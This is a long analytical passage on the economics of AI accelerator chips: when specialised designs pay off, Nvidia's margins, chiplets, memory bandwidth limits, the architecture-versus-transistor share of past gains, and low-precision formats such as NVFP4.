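The break-even formula compares chips at a single moment, but a new design takes about 18 months and then has to compete with chips that keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, built a model of this. A specialised chip costs more than a general-purpose one because fewer buyers share its NRE. For the same money, a user could buy several general-purpose chips one after another, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more computation over the whole period, which requires

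initial speed advantage ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

T is the number of years that the series of general-purpose chips would last, and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus their yearly improvement in performance per dollar. The right-hand side is their average performance over those years, relative to that of the first chip.

Thompson and Spanuth assume that both specialised and general-purpose chips cost $50 each to manufacture, and that designing the specialised chip on an older node costs $30 million. Each general-purpose chip costs another $50 for design, and users replace it every four years. If a company makes 27,000 specialised chips, each costs $1,161, including $1,111 for design. The same money would buy 11.6 general-purpose chips, which would last 46 years if used one after another. If general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year, their average performance over those 46 years is 9.7 times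 that of the first, slightly less than that of a specialised chip with a tenfold advantage.

US government price data show general-purpose processors improving by 48% a year in 2000–2004 and by 8% in 2008–2013. The slowdown greatly reduces the number of chips needed to break even:

| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
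| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The exact numbers deserve little weight, since nobody will run a chip for 46 years. They also leave out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth put at $11 per line of code, or about $500 million for a program as large as Microsoft Office. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on such long lifetimes. A tenfold advantage lasts about 6 years if competing chips improve by 48% a year and 30 years if they improve by 8%, and the designer can keep selling the chip while it is ahead.

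Thompson and Spanuth also describe a feedback loop in which users who switch to specialised chips stop paying for the development of general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch. Neural networks get their own fast-improving chips, while programs with too few users to pay for a design must keep using processors that hardly improve.

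This explains well why AI moved from CPUs to GPUs and TPUs, but it is a weaker argument for moving from GPUs to narrower chips, because GPUs have not slowed down as CPUs did. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, almost the same rate that made specialisation so hard in 2000–2004. At that rate, a twofold advantage over GPUs disappears in 1.7 years, only slightly longer than it takes to design the chip. A narrower chip, such as one with a single AI model fixed in its circuits, therefore needs a very large advantage or a very large market. Google has such a market, but must pay for a new design every generation to keep up.

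### The seller's margin

A seller's gross margin is the fraction of the price left after subtracting the production cost, so price = cost ÷ (1 − margin). If the margin falls from m₁ to m₂ and the cost stays the same, price-performance rises by a factor of (1 − m₂) ÷ (1 − m₁).

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Goods it sells for $100 therefore cost it about $25. If competition reduced the margin to 50%, buyers would get twice as much computation per dollar from the same chips. The margin can't fall to zero for long, because it also has to pay for designing the next chips. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were 8% of revenue. An 8% margin would make price-performance 3.7 times as high, a gain of about 0.56 orders of magnitude. That is roughly the most buyers could gain from lower margins,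 and they could gain it only once.

The gain for a whole datacentre would be smaller. For large models trained up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that accelerator chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17%, and energy for about a tenth. If only the chips became 3.7 times cheaper, the total would fall by about a third, so a dollar would buy 1.5 times as much computation. Nvidia also sells servers and networking equipment, so a lower margin on those would increase the gain. In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra allowed a factor of 8 for lower prices and larger scale together, and cheaper chips alone would provide only a small part of that.

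Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, although they still pay a margin to their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's GB200 first appear in Epoch AI's sales data within one quarter of each other, and the TPU has 3.3 times the peak performance per dollar. But if Nvidia had sold the GB200 at cost, it would have offered slightly more peak performance per dollar than the TPU, assuming Nvidia's company-wide margin of 73.4% applied to this chip. On these figures, Nvidia's margin accounts for the TPU's whole advantage, rather than better design. The TPU could still be the better design if it achieves higher utilisation, which a comparison of peak performance doesn't measure.

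A shift towards in-house chips can raise average price-performance even if no chip improves. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up 5% of the spending in Epoch AI's data but 11% of the computing performance. If buyers had moved $10 billion of that quarter's $60 billion from GB200s to TPUs at Google's cost, average price-performance would have risen by 29%. Most buyers can't get that price, though. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, but presumably at a profit.

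There is little sign so far that in-house chips are forcing Nvidia to charge less. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter after October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes the fall to Nvidia paying more for components while honouring prices it had already agreed, which gives buyers no extra computation per dollar. Nvidia plans to revise its prices and expects a margin of 72–73% in the following fiscal year. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, interim chief executive Colette Kress largely avoided the question.

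### Larger chips and packages

Chipmakers can't make single dies much larger than today's largest. A lithography machine prints the circuit on one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and an ordinary die has to fit inside that rectangle. *Defying Moore* puts this limit at about 830 mm², and the A100 and H100 are already about that size.

Large dies also waste more silicon. One speck of dust can ruin a die, and the larger the die, the more likely it is to contain one. If faults fall at random, the yield (the fraction of dies with no fault) is roughly

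yield = e^(−die area × faults per unit of area)

The table assumes an invented rate of one fault per 10 cm² and a $20,000 wafer.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Cost of 800 mm² of working silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 64 | 45% | $695 |
| 100 mm² | 640 | 90% | $276 |

Designers can get the benefit of small dies by joining several, called chiplets, in one package. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic dies, some made at 2 nm and others at 3 nm, with 320 billion transistors in total. Chiplets also let a company use a cheaper node for the parts that gain little from smaller transistors, and reuse a tested die in several products, which spreads its NRE over more units.

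The actual saving is smaller than the $419 difference in the table. Manufacturers already make many faulty large dies usable by including spare units and switching off the broken ones. Joining chiplets requires extra packaging and testing, and signals between dies use more energy than signals within one. Even the full $419 is only about 10% of what Google pays for TPUs equal to an H100, and under 2% of the price of an H100. Yield can't exceed 100%, so chiplets can't keep reducing this cost.

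Putting more silicon in each package can also reduce the server and network equipment needed for a given amount of computation. Suppose a new package has twice the silicon, costs twice as much and uses twice the energy, but needs no more server or network equipment. With Cottier and colleagues' cost shares, the cost of the same amount of computation falls from 100 to 77 (44 for chips, 14.5 for servers, 8.5 for networking and 10 for energy), so a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation. This is optimistic, since the larger package needs more cooling and usually faster links. Another doubling would save only half as much, because the server and network costs for that computation would already have halved.

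Wafer-scale chips take this much further. The company Cerebras makes a single processor from roughly the largest square that fits on a wafer, about 45,000 mm², or 54 times the usual limit. It avoids the yield problem by giving the chip spare cores and routing data around faulty ones. The silicon is no cheaper, since cutting a square from a round wafer wastes about a third of the wafer. The design mainly improves speed, because data can travel between cores without leaving the silicon. That lowers the cost of an operation only for work that would otherwise spend a lot of time waiting for data.

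### Many chips as one machine

Using more chips for a job normally makes it faster but slightly more expensive. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 chip-days of arithmetic. Ten chips would finish it in about 100 days. A thousand chips would do the arithmetic in one day, but if they also spent six hours exchanging results, the job would take 1.25 days and use 1,250 chip-days. It would run about 80 times as fast as on ten chips and cost about 25% more.

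Faster links recover some of that loss. If they halve the time spent exchanging results, the job takes 1,125 chip-days, a saving of 10%. Links can save at most 20% in this example, because that is the share of chip time spent waiting. But if the faster links cost twice as much, they would raise the cost of the system by 17%, based on Cottier and colleagues' cost shares, and the owner would lose money on them. The owner might still buy them to get the model sooner.

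Links can save more when a company runs a trained model for many users, because they allow larger batches, in which each weight read from memory is used for more users. Suppose there are eight chips, and each chip holds a full copy of a model and serves 25 users, so each weight it reads is used for 25 users. If each chip instead holds an eighth of the model and the eight chips serve all 200 users together, each weight read is used for 200. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation, so this works only if the links are fast. Larger batches also save only the time and energy spent reading weights, and the gain shrinks once the multipliers are busy most of the time.

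### When more demand raises prices

Economies of scale depend on suppliers being able to produce more at the same unit cost or less. In a shortage, extra orders raise the price of components instead. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion over two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company attributed most of the latest increase to long-term contracts for memory. It has also signed agreements with packaging companies and may pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand. Nvidia's size helps it secure parts but doesn't necessarily make them cheaper, and buyers will share the cost when it revises its prices. New factories could reverse the rise in component prices.

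The rising cost of wafers looks more lasting. *Defying Moore* reports that a 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm one. The cost per transistor has still halved because smaller transistors let more fit on each wafer, but the step from 5 nm to 3 nm reduced it by only 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* cites an IBS estimate of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, about 50% more than for a 3 nm one. At that price, each transistor will cost more than at 3 nm unless the wafer has at least 50% more working transistors.

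Analysts disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. Patel and Ahmad (2022) wrote that it finally rises at 3 nm, while SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* says it still falls at 5 nm and 3 nm for companies that buy many wafers. The difference in manufacturing cost is 4%, so both could be right for different buyers. Mask sets rise in cost faster than wafers do, and the added mask cost can easily exceed what a small buyer saves on transistors.

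Factories have fixed costs too. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers with leading-edge factories in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016, one of which then stopped developing newer nodes. Each remaining manufacturer can spread the cost of a factory over more wafers, but its customers have fewer alternatives if it raises prices.

### Paying for more designs

As sales of AI chips grow, companies can afford more new designs. If they spend 5% of their revenue on designs that cost $542 million each, they need about $11 billion of sales for every design. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose from an annual rate of $15 billion in early 2023, enough for one such design a year, to $240 billion by late 2025, enough for 22. Companies can then update their chips more often, or make separate chips for training and for running models. The extra designs lower the price of computation only if they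 have better architectures or better transistors than the chips they replace, so this benefit of scale can repeat only while designers still have improvements to make.

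## How much of the progress in AI chips so far came from architecture?

Architecture accounts for roughly 55% to 85% of the growth in the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, measured in orders of magnitude. This counts shorter number formats as architecture. The range is wide because nobody can run an old design on new transistors, so every estimate of the gain from new transistors depends on a model or a convention. The split is even less certain for price-performance, because chip prices also rose.

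### The total gain per dollar

The longest simple comparison is between two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price, adjusted for inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is growth of 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 49%. Performance alone grew by 0.26 OOM a year, and the higher price offset about a third of that. The GB300 has two large dies where the P100 has one, so performance per die grew about 100-fold.

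Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations (operations multiplied by the bits in each number), which removes some of the gain from using shorter numbers but not all of it. Halving the length of the numbers raises a chip's score only if its speed more than doubles, which is possible because the multipliers shrink to about a quarter of their size.

Epoch AI's quarterly series asks a different question, namely what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought:

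performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them

The series covers 24 chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, when average performance rose from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This is the same rate as in the P100 comparison, but the match is partly luck. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Using only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. Three years of data with one big change of generation can't establish a long-run trend.

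The series also rises when a chip's price falls, even if neither its architecture nor its process improves. The H100's performance per dollar went up by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.

### Growth at a fixed precision

One way to estimate what specialisation added is to measure progress without it. An older study by Epoch AI looked at 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measured their speed on 32-bit numbers, which mostly leaves out short formats and matrix units. Performance per dollar grew by 0.122 OOM a year, doubling every two and a half years. For the 91 GPUs with data on 16-bit numbers, the rate was 0.131, with a 95% interval of 0.083 to 0.179, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. (Forecasters have used this trend as a baseline, which a later section examines.)

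Nine years of growth at 0.122 orders of magnitude a year would multiply performance per dollar by 12.5. The P100 comparison gives 37, so the features that the older trend misses seem to have contributed a further factor of about three. That factor is probably too low, because the 470 GPUs include many gaming cards, while the GB300's price includes the large profit margin that Nvidia now earns on datacentre chips. Some of the gain from better design therefore went to Nvidia's shareholders instead of its customers.

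Comparing speed per chip avoids the problem with prices. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) finds that speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year, and that matrix units and number formats designed for AI added further gains. At that rate, a chip becomes 16 times as fast in nine years. The GB300 is 200 times as fast as the P100, which leaves a factor of 12 or 13 for matrix units, short formats and any growth in the amount of silicon beyond the usual trend.

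The 16-fold part didn't come entirely from better manufacturing either. Rahman attributes the improvement both to manufacturing, including higher transistor counts, and to specialised design. Measuring at a fixed precision excludes the gain from changing precision but still includes gains from several other architectural changes.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown in a keynote at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. He said that the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. The K20X of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and the H100 could do about 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. He divided the gain into four factors:

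| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 1.2 |
| Instructions that do more work each, such as matrix products | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Better transistors (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.0 |

These are a vendor's figures for peak speed, and the last factor, the doubling from skipping zeros, is the easiest to discount. The H100 achieves it only if developers have removed two of every four neighbouring weights. Without it, the gain is 500-fold, or 86% a year instead of 100%. Formats and instructions then contribute a factor of 200, which is 85% of the gain measured in orders of magnitude, and transistors contribute the other 15%.

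Dally's factor of 16 for number formats is plausible because it falls between two estimates from the square rule for multipliers. Going from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit whole numbers saves a factor of 9, and going to the H100's 8-bit floating-point format, which has four significant bits, saves a factor of 36.

The factor of 2.5 for transistors seems too low to be the whole gain from the manufacturing process. An H100 does about 66 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers using its ordinary cores, which is 17 times the K20X's speed. Short number formats, matrix instructions and skipping zeros don't contribute to that speedup, so something else must have contributed a factor of nearly seven beyond the 2.5. The obvious candidate is the H100's much larger number of transistors. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, a circuit shrinks to about a fifth of its area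 between 16 nm and 5 nm alone.

Dally's process factor probably covers something narrower, such as the fall in energy per operation. This would make sense for a chip limited by heat, since extra transistors are of little use if the chip can't switch them without overheating. But it means that his other factors include the benefit of having room for the matrix units. If the whole 17-fold gain on ordinary cores counted as process, architecture would get a factor of about 30 instead of 200, or 55% of the 500-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. That is too low, because the H100 is also a larger chip that uses more power, and its ordinary cores are better designed than the K20X's. The right figure for architecture is therefore somewhere between 30 and 200, depending on how one divides the joint effect of more transistors and designs that can use them.

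In Epoch AI's unit, the same two chips show a gain of 125 times, or 0.21 OOM a year, because going from 32 to 8 bits divides the 500 by four. Both figures are correct. A developer whose model works as well with 8-bit numbers gets 500 times the useful operations at peak, while one whose model needs 32 bits gets 17 times.

### Modelling the transistors' share

*Defying Moore*, by Davies and Sankaralingam, approaches the question from the other side and estimates how much faster the same architecture would run on better transistors. Its model divides a program's running time into three parts: time limited by arithmetic, time limited by memory bandwidth, and time limited by latency (delays that neither more arithmetic nor more bandwidth would remove). Each part then speeds up by its own factor:

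speedup = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ its speedup + bandwidth share ÷ its speedup + latency share ÷ its speedup)

For language models, Davies and Sankaralingam use shares of 64%, 26% and 10%. Between 12 nm and 3 nm, 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times. They hold memory bandwidth constant. Latency improves with some power of the extra area, and taking the square root gives a factor of 2.6. The result is

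1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Three generations of better transistors would make a language model run at most 2.9 times as fast, compared with eight times under a traditional reading of Moore's law. For a wider set of AI tasks, the maximum is 2.1 times.

The estimated speedup depends mostly on the bandwidth assumption. Even if arithmetic took no time, the speedup would be only 3.4, because the 26% spent waiting for memory stays the same. The 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic is generous, because the power of each circuit falls only to 43% in the article's scaling table, so 6.7 times as many circuits would draw almost three times the power. But cutting the arithmetic gain to a third to allow for this lowers the overall speedup only from 2.9 to 2.3.

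Davies and Sankaralingam hold bandwidth constant because designers can attach fast memory to chips made on old nodes, so faster memory isn't a benefit of smaller transistors on the processor. That is reasonable for measuring what the processor's transistors contribute. But 2.9 is a poor estimate of how a real 3 nm product compares with a 12 nm one, since the newer product will almost always have faster memory too.

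The shares come from BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Davies and Sankaralingam argue that larger language models have a similar structure. They do, but a chatbot that produces text one word at a time spends much more of its time on memory access than BERT does, so faster arithmetic would speed it up even less.

The formula predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 and the measured speedup was 1.2. These tests used the chips' actual arithmetic speed and bandwidth, so the results support the way the formula combines the three parts, but they don't show that moving to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast.

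The same test also covers the step from Nvidia's V100, made on a 12 nm process, to its A100, made on a 7 nm one. For language models, the predicted gain from the process was about 2.0 times and the total measured gain was 2.1 times, which leaves almost nothing for architecture. This understates architecture's part, because the A100's gain didn't come in the way the model predicts. Its arithmetic was 2.6 times as fast, less than the 3.4 times that the scaling table allows, and its memory was 1.7 times as fast. Still, the V100 already had Tensor Cores, and the test didn't count shorter numbers as a gain. Much architectural progress comes in the generation that introduces a new feature, so a ten-year average like Dally's hides how uneven that progress is.

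### A 12 nm design against newer chips

Davies and Sankaralingam used Galileo, the simulated 12 nm chip described earlier, to test whether architecture could make up for older transistors. It has about 2,000 small cores with wide vector units. The cores send one another data without waiting for a request, which eliminates request traffic. The chip also omits the large register files that GPUs need.

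| | Version for comparison with the A100 | Version for comparison with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process (Galileo / Nvidia) | 12 nm / 7 nm | 12 nm / 5 nm |
| Peak, trillion 16-bit operations per second | 324 / 312 | 590 / 756 |
| Galileo's speed relative to Nvidia's, inference | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Galileo's speed relative to Nvidia's, training | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Performance per watt relative to Nvidia's, inference | 7 | 3.8 |

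Only the Nvidia results in these comparisons come from real hardware. Nvidia published some of the A100 results, and Davies and Sankaralingam measured the rest. The H100 results are speedups that Nvidia published. Galileo's speed figures come from a simulation that replays the operations of real AI programs, and its power and area figures come from estimation tools.

The first version has almost the same peak speed as the A100, so its whole advantage comes from better utilisation. The second version does less well because its 12 nm transistors take up so much space that the chip reaches the size limit before it matches the H100's peak speed. It is also slower than the H100 at training BERT, where Nvidia's chip converts numbers to 8 bits automatically. Davies and Sankaralingam point out that Galileo could do the same, since the conversion doesn't need smaller transistors.

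The energy figures are more doubtful than the speed figures. The first version is rated at 200 watts and the A100 at 250, so at 2.5 times the speed it would do about 3.1 times as much work per watt. The claimed factor of seven must depend on estimates of how much power the chip would draw in use, which no one can check without building the chip.

Galileo is weak evidence about past progress in any case, because it doesn't measure how much the architectures that companies sold contributed. It suggests only that a good enough architecture could have beaten a two-generation advantage in transistors.

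### What FLOP/s leaves out

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips isolates the effect of memory almost perfectly, because they have the same die and peak FLOP/s, but the H200 has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 runs the language model Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's price-performance series combines the two chips and uses the H100's specifications for both, so it doesn't include this gain.

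A calculation in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* shows why memory can matter so much. A model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights is spread over 20 H100s. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 3.2 trillion operations, which the 20 chips can do in 0.05 milliseconds. But the chips also have to read all 1.6 trillion bytes of weights from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds at their combined 60 trillion bytes per second. The multipliers are busy only 0.2% of the time, so doubling their speed would barely reduce the time per token.

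Larger batches help, and with about 500 users, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. This works less well for AI agents, which keep long records of code, documents and their own earlier steps. The chips store intermediate results for every token of such a record to avoid recalculating them. Each user's results take up separate memory and have to be read again for every new token, so adding users also adds reading.

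Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. An article on ALLPCB gives doubling times of about 4.1 years for memory bandwidth and 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 15 times as fast over nine years, while bandwidth grows less than fivefold. A trend in FLOP/s therefore overstates progress on work limited by memory bandwidth, unless designers find ways around that limit, in which case the trend can understate progress.

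*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which is meant to account for this. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once, based on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, each request in the assumed workload comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones.

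Recent progress looks very different when measured by the index. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their total peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for half of the total peak speed but 73% of the capacity, so for the same peak speed they could serve about 2.7 times as many requests as the other chips did on average.

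The index is a model that doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against a language model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted. Comparisons between chips remain valid if other chips fall short by the same fraction, but the index exaggerates the recent gain if software for older chips is more mature.

### The same chips, compared in different ways

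The step from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell is the best recent test of architecture. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes both on versions of its 5 nm process, so almost none of the improvement can have come from smaller transistors in the processor. The size of the improvement depends heavily on what one measures.

| Measure | GB300 relative to Hopper |
|---|---|
| Peak bit-operations per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2.3 |
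| Agent requests per chip, modelled (Li) | 8 |
| AI agents served per megawatt, by Nvidia's account | up to 20 |
| Tokens per dollar when users want fast answers, by Nvidia's account | up to 35 |
| Tokens per megawatt when users want fast answers, by Nvidia's account | up to 50 |

The claim about agents comes from Nvidia, and the last two come from a company announcement reproduced in IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). These are the best results Nvidia could find, and they depend on how fast the system must respond. An older system can answer quickly only with small batches, while the 72 linked GPUs in a Blackwell rack can share the weights and still answer in time. Blackwell's advantage therefore becomes very large near the fastest response the older system can manage. A SemiWiki summary of independent tests puts the advantage in tokens per dollar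 at 9.7 to 65 times, depending on response speed.

The size of the gain also depends on whether output is measured per dollar or per megawatt. If output per megawatt rises 50-fold and output per dollar only 35-fold, each megawatt of the new equipment must cost about 43% more than the old. Output per megawatt matters more to a company that can't get more electricity, while output per dollar matters more to one that is short of money.

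One chip can produce more per watt than another but less per chip. In 2026 OpenAI presented its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, which only runs trained models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports OpenAI's claim that Jalapeño produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Jalapeño has half the GB300's rated power, so 1.9 times the GB300's output per kilowatt would mean 5% less output per chip. The comparison left out a common technique that lets Nvidia's chips predict several tokens at a time. With that technique, Jalapeño's best result falls to about 1.5 times Nvidia's output per kilowatt.

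Small changes in hardware can also have larger effects than you would predict from the specifications. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Blackwell systems with the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and costs 1.2 times as much to own and run, so by those figures it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. On one large model, SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times as much. The GB300 has more memory, so it could spread the model across its chips in a way that didn't fit on the GB200.

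By Li's modelled measure, the GB300 is an eightfold gain over the H200, with nearly the same transistor technology. A factor of about two comes from using two dies instead of one. The other factor of four comes from shorter number formats, better links and more memory, though the memory gain is partly due to better manufacturing by memory chip makers. Nvidia is unlikely to repeat this gain soon. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per GPU.

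## Which architectural gains are still available, and what do they cost in flexibility?

Most of the remaining gains come from moving less data. Number formats can be halved only once or twice more, and better utilisation can make training at most a few times faster. But a GPU generating text for a few users uses almost all its time and energy on things other than arithmetic. Simulations suggest that a chip built around one small model could cut the energy per token more than a hundredfold. It would produce only five to seven times as many tokens as a GPU, though, unless its designers also changed the model. Such a chip also loses much of its value when developers switch to a different kind of model.

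### Using fewer than 8 bits

Weight precision can be halved three times between 8 bits and 1, or twice starting from 4 bits, but the last halving may not be fully usable. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that weights need at least 1.58 bits, the information in a ternary weight, which can be −1, 0 or 1. If so, weights can shrink by another factor of 5 from 8 bits, or 2.5 from 4 bits. The argument is about which functions a network can represent, so it doesn't show that anyone can train a good ternary model.

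Nvidia's Blackwell chips support a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Its numbers come in only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each positive or negative, so every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. For example, if the largest number in a block is 0.30, dividing by a scale factor of 0.05 turns it into 6. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4 and rounds to 2, which represents 0.10. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero, so one large number can cause the small ones in its block to be lost. The scale factors add half a bit per number, so the format uses about 1.8 times less memory than 8-bit numbers. Arithmetic is twice as fast as at 8 bits on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300.

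Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the longest 4-bit training run documented by that year. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects the gap is partly noise. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit training recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens. The best recipe's final loss was within 1.2% of the loss from 16-bit training for the smaller model and within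 0.81% for the larger.

Both projects kept part of the network at higher precision. Nvidia left 16% of the 12-billion-weight model's linear layers, which do the large matrix multiplications, at 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every such layer of the 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. These exceptions take up a lot of time. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest runs six times as fast, as on a GB300, the overall speedup over 16-bit training is

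1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6) = 3.4

Training entirely at 8 bits is already twice as fast as at 16, so going from 8 to 4 bits speeds up training by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3. On a GB200, the factor is 1.4. Running the exceptions to 4-bit training at 8 bits would raise these factors to 2.3 and 1.7.

Kim (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, calls 8-bit and 4-bit training standard for frontier models, but notes that there is hardly any theory on how few bits would be enough. In Kim's idealised model, training starts to need more steps when each step carries, on average, less than one bit of information per weight about how to adjust the weights. That would leave room to go below 4 bits, though Kim doesn't claim that the result describes real 4-bit systems.

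Results below 4 bits mostly concern running models, not training them. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), an earlier project called ParetoQ tested formats of 1 to 4 bits on models with up to 8 billion weights. Doing about 90% of the training at full precision and then switching to few bits gave better results than using few bits from the start, and models with 2 bits or fewer needed more training data. A developer would therefore save little on training and might even spend more.

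Ternary weights would make arithmetic much simpler, since multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 only requires subtracting, skipping or adding. But the usual tests can miss damage to the model. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports that the measured knowledge capacity of ternary models fell by more than half during training while their loss barely changed. The training schedule caused the drop, so a better schedule may fix it. The affected models also had at most 50 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

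Compression can also shrink weights without changing their values. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) finds that 16-bit weights in the BF16 format contain only 11 to 12 bits of information, so perfect compression would save 25% to 31% of the memory. This gain largely overlaps with that from shorter formats, because a 4-bit format already discards most of those bits.

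A developer using 8 bits can expect to gain a factor of about 1.5 to 3 by moving to 4 bits. Going below 4 bits would reduce the memory traffic for weights by at most another factor of 2.5, and would be useful only if the model stayed good enough.

### When more FLOP/s buys nothing

To write one token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses and do a multiplication and an addition with it for each user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for a chip that reads and calculates at the same time:

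time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × users ÷ FLOP/s)

An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second and do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting the doubling from skipping zeros. For a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, reading the weights takes 2.7 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.008 milliseconds per user. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

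| Users | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Time per token | With twice the FLOP/s | With twice the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 2.7 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 333 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

With fewer than 333 users, extra FLOP/s buys nothing. At exactly 333, the chip has to improve both its arithmetic and its memory to get any faster. The balance point is

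users = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

so a new chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory needs twice as many users to keep its multipliers busy.

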